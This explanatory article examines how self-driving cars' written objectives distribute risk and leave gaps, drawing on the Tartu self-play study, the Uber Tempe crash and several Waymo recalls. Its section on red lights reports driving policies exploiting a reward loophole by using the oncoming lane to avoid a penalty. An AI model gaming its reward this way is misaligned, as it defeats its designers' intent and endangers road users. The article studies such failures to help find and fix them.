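A car that protects only its passenger passes at 1 metre. One that minimises the average risk passes at 1.5 metres, and one that minimises the difference in risk passes at 2 metres. If the car minimises the average plus w times the difference, it chooses 2 metres whenever w is above one sixth. The designer then accepts more risk overall to distribute it more equally.

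A maximum acceptable risk of 8 millionths would rule out the closest pass however the other terms were weighted. The worst-off term may be about the same for all three distances. If the car drives at the same speed each time, hitting the worker would do about the same harm in every case, though slowing down would reduce that harm.

Geisslinger and colleagues tested their planner on 2,000 simulated scenarios and compared it with a selfish version that considered only the risk to the car's own occupants. Their planner exposed other road users to less risk than the selfish version did. This confirms that the cost function redistributes risk as intended in simulation. The test doesn't show which distribution is fair, because the researchers chose the weights. Errors in the predicted probabilities or harms would also change who bears the risk.

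### Are dilemmas too rare to matter?

*Doubting Driverless Dilemmas* (De Freitas, Anthony, Censi and Alvarez, 2020) argues that engineers should spend little time on unavoidable crashes. A car faces a dilemma of the kind philosophers describe only if it cannot avoid a crash, still has enough control to choose whom to hit, and recognises the situation in time. The researchers argue that these conditions will seldom occur together, and that a car that tried to detect them could easily be wrong.

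A false alarm could make a car swerve at someone to avoid a collision that was never going to happen. Braking early and keeping a safe distance will also prevent far more injuries than a rule for choosing victims. The Cruise crash gives this argument some support, since ranking the possible victims would not have helped the pedestrian when the software did not know she was under the car.

The argument works well against designing cars around emergencies with two certain victims, but it is weaker against Geisslinger and colleagues, whose planner distributes small risks on every trajectory. Johannes Himmelreich argued in *Never Mind the Trolley* (2018) that ordinary manoeuvres, such as approaching a crossing with a limited view, also raise ethical questions. A car that slows down there delays its passengers but reduces the risk to pedestrians.

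The same applies to the distance between a car and a cyclist. No single pass is likely to end in a crash, but over a fleet's 100 million passes, small differences in risk lead to injuries. At the invented risks in the table, if each pass involved one worker and one passenger, passing at 1 metre would lead to the equivalent of 1,000 worst-case injuries to workers and 100 to passengers. At 1.5 metres, the figures would be 500 and 200. Engineers who train a policy to copy human drivers also choose between such outcomes, because the policy learns the distances those drivers left.

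## What do written objectives leave out?

A planner can weigh passing distances because someone wrote them into a formula, but other things that matter on the road are left out. An objective can omit an outcome, such as delaying an ambulance behind the car, or a situation, such as a road that police have closed without a sign. It can also have a loophole that a policy exploits.

To a bystander, all of these look much like the behavior of a car that misread the scene or had too little practice. The example of the stopped van shows how they differ.

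| Fault | Example at the van | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome nobody priced | The car waits and holds up an ambulance, and no term counts other people's delay | A new term |
| Situation nobody described | Police have parked the van there to close the road, and the car drives round it as it would any parked vehicle | A new rule |
| Loophole | The car drives along the pavement, because only the centre line carries a penalty | A reworded penalty |
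| Perception failure | The car takes a worker beside the van for a traffic cone | Better sensing |
| Training failure | The reward favours crossing the line, but the policy met few stopped vans in training and waits | More practice |

Engineers who have the car's records can often tell these faults apart. They use the objective to score what the car did and what it should have done, given the scene as it really was. If what it should have done scores higher, the fault probably lies in perception or training. If what it did scores as high or higher, the fault is in the objective. A tie suggests a missing term, which is on Knox and colleagues' checklist of faults. Outsiders can rarely run this test, because companies do not publish their objectives.

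### Driving round a red light

For their August 2026 study, *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, researchers at the University of Tartu in Estonia wrote their own reward and trained two driving policies by self-play. The training used a map of Tartu with 436 km of lanes, where they eventually want to run a real car. They then tested the policies in the CARLA simulator and watched recordings of the failures.

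In the training simulator, a traffic light is a coloured line across the lane that enters the junction. A car loses up to 1 point for crossing the line when it is red. The line does not extend across the oncoming lane, so some cars used that lane to drive round the line and through the junction without a penalty.

The researchers inspected 110 red-light violations by one of the policies and attributed about 16 per cent to this loophole. Most of the rest occurred because CARLA also penalises a car that has already crossed the line but has not fully entered the junction when the light turns red, which the training reward allowed. Attributing every violation CARLA counted to the loophole would have overstated its frequency about sixfold.

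An extra penalty for driving through the junction on red would close the loophole. A policy will not necessarily exploit a loophole in its reward, though. Gigaflow's policy hardly ever ran red lights in the same tests, even though, as far as the Tartu researchers can tell, its designers modelled the lights and the reward in much the same way. Some of the policies that exploited Roach's loophole at traffic lights stopped doing so with more training.

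The missing penalty at stop signs was deliberate. The Tartu map stores stop signs and give-way signs as the same kind of line, and because give-way signs are much more common in the city, the researchers treated every line as one. A car therefore lost nothing by crossing a line without stopping. CARLA does require a stop, and the researchers watched 117 violations there:

- In 62 per cent, the car had nobody to give way to.
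- In 24 per cent, it stopped for another vehicle, but before or after the sign.
- In 14 per cent, it did not stop and created a dangerous situation.

The missing penalty is enough to explain the first two groups, since the policy behaved as a driver should at a give-way sign. The dangerous cases need a further explanation, because the reward did penalise collisions. A policy that had fully learned from that reward should have avoided the danger with or without a sign.

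### Traffic rules that nobody rewarded

The policy learned to follow some traffic rules without being rewarded specifically for following them. The researchers checked its behaviour by hand in test scenes they built on the Tartu map.

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Turning, after starting in the wrong lane | Changed lanes before the turn in 127 of 128 scenes |
| Two cars meeting at a junction or roundabout, one behind a stop line | No collisions in 63 scenes, but the car behind the line gave way in only 41 per cent |
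| Pedestrian waiting at a crosswalk | Stopped in 39 per cent of 64 scenes |
| Pedestrian already on the crosswalk | Stopped in 14 per cent, drove behind the pedestrian in 71 per cent and in front in 15 per cent |

The policy probably learned to turn from the correct lane because turning from the wrong one cuts across other cars and leads to collisions. Avoiding a collision at a junction also requires one car to go first, but the score doesn't depend on which. In 59 per cent of the scenes, the car on the main road gave way to the one on the side road. When the researchers hid the stop lines from the policy, its behaviour changed in only one scene, so it had apparently learned to negotiate without them.

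This works when every car runs the same policy, but a human driver on the main road expects the other car to wait. Two of the policy's 15 collisions with vehicles in CARLA happened because it did not yield at a four-way stop. Self-play taught the policy to avoid collisions but not the convention people use for yielding. Cornelisse and colleagues found the same mismatch.

The crosswalk results depend on what counts as giving way. The researchers count driving behind a pedestrian as yielding, which brings the total to 85 per cent. The pedestrian might not consider this yielding, and the reward had no term for how close the car came or how frightening that was.

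Adding the missing rules may be difficult. The researchers suggest a penalty for driving past people who are waiting to cross, but they have not found a general way to compute whether a car has given way at a stop line. For such rules, they propose learning from human driving as well.

### A pedestrian outside the crosswalk

An omission of this kind contributed to the first pedestrian death in a collision with a self-driving test car. On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber car in Tempe, Arizona, hit Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published its findings in 2019 in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*.

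The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her at different times as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, but never as a pedestrian, because its design did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Each time the classification changed, the software stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path, so it failed to detect that she was walking into the car's lane.

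The software detected the danger 1.2 seconds before the impact. Uber had been worried about false alarms, so it designed the system to delay emergency braking for one second while the system checked the hazard and the operator had a chance to take over. After that second, the car could brake at up to 7 m/s², but only if this would prevent the collision altogether. By then it could not, so the system sounded an alert and began to slow the car gradually before it hit Herzberg at 63 km/h.

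The wrong classifications resulted partly from a situation that nobody had described, although in a log they look like a perception failure. The braking rule also gave no value to making an unavoidable crash less severe. Full braking during the one-second delay could have reduced the car's speed by up to 25 km/h. A violation measure based on impact energy, like the one Censi and colleagues propose, would have favoured braking even if the car still hit the pedestrian.

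The NTSB named the probable cause as the operator's failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone. It also criticised how Uber assessed safety risks and supervised its operators. The design relied on the operator in the situations the software handled worst. Uber later removed the one-second delay and let the car brake hard to reduce the severity of a crash.

### Waymo and the school buses

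In the United States, drivers generally have to stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights, and stay stopped until the flashing ends. On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car slowed to 8 km/h for a bus and then drove on before the bus retracted its stop arm. Media reports of another such incident led NHTSA, the federal road safety agency, to open an investigation on 17 October, which it describes in *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025).

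Waymo recalled 3,067 vehicles that December and explained the cause in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which it filed with NHTSA. Its cars have a feature that keeps them from holding up priority vehicles, including school buses. In August 2025, Waymo released software that predicted other road users' intentions in a new way. With this software, a car that had stopped for a school bus sometimes determined that it was in the bus's way and drove on to clear the path.

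The software already had a sensible rule against blocking buses before the trouble began, but the objective didn't reliably specify whether that rule or staying stopped took priority. This omission had no visible effect until the predictions changed. The filing is unusually direct evidence of a fault in how a robotaxi's software ranked two demands. It also shows why engineers need to retest the objective after changing another part of the system.

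Waymo's software update stops its cars from prioritizing clearing the way over waiting for the school bus. According to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), the company installed the update between 5 and 17 November 2025 and said it believed its cars now did better than human drivers in these situations. The school district in Austin, Texas, reported five more incidents that month, some of which may have involved cars that did not yet have the update.

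The incidents continued long after every car had the remedy. On 9 November 2026, NHTSA announced a new inquiry, called a recall query, into 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA counted happened after Waymo completed the remedy. Austin's schools had documented 19 violations, including one in which a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing the street.

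This record shows that the remedy did not solve the whole problem, but it does not show that Waymo ranked the two rules wrongly again. A car can also pass a school bus because it did not recognise the flashing lights, or because a person told it to go. NHTSA intends the query to establish the causes and to judge the remedy.

### Construction zones and closed lanes

Waymo's next recalls involved places where the usual markings no longer applied. In April 2026, six of its cars drove past ramp-closure signs into freeway construction zones in Phoenix. On 18 May, seven more drove between cones into closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area, and the company suspended freeway driving. In June, it decided to recall 3,871 vehicles.

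In the updated filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo explains that its cars gave too much priority to avoiding other dangers on the freeway, failed to detect that they were in a construction zone, or both. The first would be a fault in the objective and the second a fault in perception. Waymo states that the Phoenix cars did not recognise the signs, but it does not say whether one or both explanations apply in the Bay Area. Its remedy improved recognition and changed the priorities.

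The previous month's recall over flooding separates the two more clearly. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), a Waymo car on a faster road might detect a flooded lane that it possibly could not cross, but only slow down instead of stopping. In those cases the car detected the hazard but did not respond strongly enough.

Waymo resumed freeway driving on 25 June, but its cars entered closed lanes eight more times between 1 October and 6 November. That day, the company updated the software to reduce the cars' exposure to closed lanes. Three days later, three cars entered lanes closed off with cones, according to the recall filing cited in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) and *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026).

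#### The police traffic break

At about the same time, a Waymo car tried to pass highway patrol cars that were running a traffic break. During a traffic break, a police car with its lights on weaves slowly across all the lanes to hold back traffic, for example so that someone can clear debris ahead. In *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, Hogan writes that his first traffic break confused him, but he used common sense and stayed behind the police car.

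The car's written objective may not have covered traffic breaks, which have no closure sign, red light or cones. If the objective treated the police car as an ordinary slow vehicle, the self-driving car could make progress by passing it and would break no rule until it used the shoulder, as it briefly did. The video of the incident cannot confirm this explanation, because the software may have had a rule for traffic breaks and failed to recognise this one.

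California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways starting 11 November, citing both the construction zones and the traffic break. Waymo responded that the construction-zone incidents involved no injuries or collisions and that it was working with the state to resume service, as Paoletto (2026) reports in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*. Waymo also paused freeway rides in its other markets. The state's restriction stays in place until the company corrects the problems.

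#### When an officer disappears from view

On 19 November Waymo filed two more recalls, each apparently covering its whole fleet of 4,488 vehicles. One concerns closed freeway lanes, and Waymo was still working on a permanent remedy at the end of the month. The other concerns junctions where a person directs traffic by hand. That recall followed a collision in which a Waymo car obeyed an officer's directions until something temporarily blocked its view of the officer, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). Waymo had finished updating the software for this fault on 6 November.

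The collision illustrates how a rule can cover a situation but leave out part of it. Suppose the rule requires the car to stay still while it sees an officer's stop signal. If a lorry passes in front of the officer, the car no longer sees the signal, so the rule allows it to go. A rule to stay still until the officer waves the car on would keep it still while the lorry passes, but the car would wait indefinitely if the officer left without waving. Waymo has not published its rule, so the fault could also lie in how the software keeps track of people it can no longer see.

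A company spokesperson described the two recalls as standard steps in refining the technology as it expands to more complex driving.

### What Waymo's crash figures can show

Waymo also answers criticism with its crash record. When it announced the school-bus recall, it said that its cars had "twelve times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers" (Bloomberg Government, *Waymo Plans Software Recall to Address Bus Incidents*, 2025). Rivers cites a more recent company figure of 95 per cent fewer serious crashes. In an analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026, Waymo found 82 per cent fewer injury crashes of all kinds than in similar human driving (Fortune, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...*, 2026).

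These are strong results, and a few dozen violations do not refute them, but they don't show most of the omissions described here. Waymo reported no collisions from the fault behind its school-bus recall or from the closed-lane entries, so those events add nothing to a count of injury crashes. If a company judged its objective by that count alone, it would not notice that a car routinely passed stopped school buses until the car injured a child.

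### Finding omissions before deployment

#### Searching simulated drives for failures

A simulator can run far more difficult drives than a test fleet, and an algorithm can concentrate on those that go wrong. *CounterPlay*, which retries failed drives with different style weights, shows how such a search can work. During each drive, the policy's training algorithm keeps estimating how much reward is still to come. A sharp fall in the estimate suggests that the drive has started to go wrong, so the search restarts from the last saved moment before the estimate fell below a threshold:

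threshold = V_max − ρ · (V_max − V_f)

V_max is the highest estimate in the period before the failure, V_f is the estimate at the failure, and ρ is a number between 0 and 1. If the estimates are 0.9 and 0.1 and ρ is 0.5, the threshold is 0.5. The search tries five driving styles from that moment. It accepts a retry only if the car completes its task and no other vehicle has a new or earlier crash as a result. It then repeats the winning attempt with new random numbers to check that the success was not luck.

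Training on these corrections improved the policy's BehaviorBench scores in all eight kinds of simulated traffic and used 1 per cent as much simulated driving as the original training. Most of a well-trained policy's failures were drives in which the car kept waiting and ran out of time.

But the search counts only collisions, leaving the road and running out of time as failures. If one of the Tartu cars drove round a red light through the oncoming lane and arrived safely, the search would count the trip as a success. A longer list, such as the 19 rules in ScenicRules, would catch more failures, but someone still has to write the list.

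The Tartu researchers found their loophole by testing the policy against rules other people had written and then watching the recordings. Their experiment with hidden stop lines is also easy to copy. If removing a sign from the policy's input hardly changes the driving, the policy is not using the sign. Neither method helps with situations the simulator cannot produce, such as traffic breaks if its designers never thought of them.

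#### Fallback rules for unfamiliar situations

A fallback rule sets what the car does when no specific rule fits, so designers do not have to foresee every situation. Waymo's June remedy included a fallback rule that slows the car when it detects that it may be in a construction zone.

All the company's driverless vehicles had the new software by 29 June, but cars still entered closed lanes 11 times that autumn. The fallback may have made those entries less dangerous, since it is meant to slow cars in a suspected zone, but the public accounts do not give the cars' speeds. The fallback also has no effect if the car detects nothing unusual.

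Designers must also choose how cautious the fallback should be. Slowing down was not enough at a flooded lane, but stopping on an open freeway could cause a rear-end collision. Uber's design delayed emergency braking because braking for every false alarm would also have been hazardous.

Keeping the car off a whole type of road is simpler, and Waymo has now done this twice with freeways. While the restriction lasts, it completely prevents the known fault but makes trips slower. It cannot solve problems with school buses or hand signals, because cars encounter those on ordinary city streets.

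#### Asking a person

A car can also stop and request help from a remote worker. The worker may understand a scene that no rule covers, but has to answer correctly and in time. During San Francisco's power cut, too many cars requested help at once for workers to answer them all in time. In Austin, a worker gave one car a wrong answer on an ordinary morning.

According to the preliminary account in NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a Waymo car with nobody inside was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus that was picking up students on 12 January 2026. The car sent a remote worker in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker replied "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. Five human drivers also passed the bus, and nobody was hit.

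The car had detected that it might have to wait, and its first response was right. A better ranking of rules would not have prevented the violation if the software treated the worker's answer as correct. A possible safeguard is to require a second confirmation when the answer contradicts what the cameras show, though this would make more cars wait longer.

Waymo's June remedy also made more remote help available to cars that enter a freeway construction zone. This help can get a car out, but a car will request help before entering only if it has detected a problem. The six cars in Phoenix had not recognised the closure signs, so the signs did not prompt them to request help.
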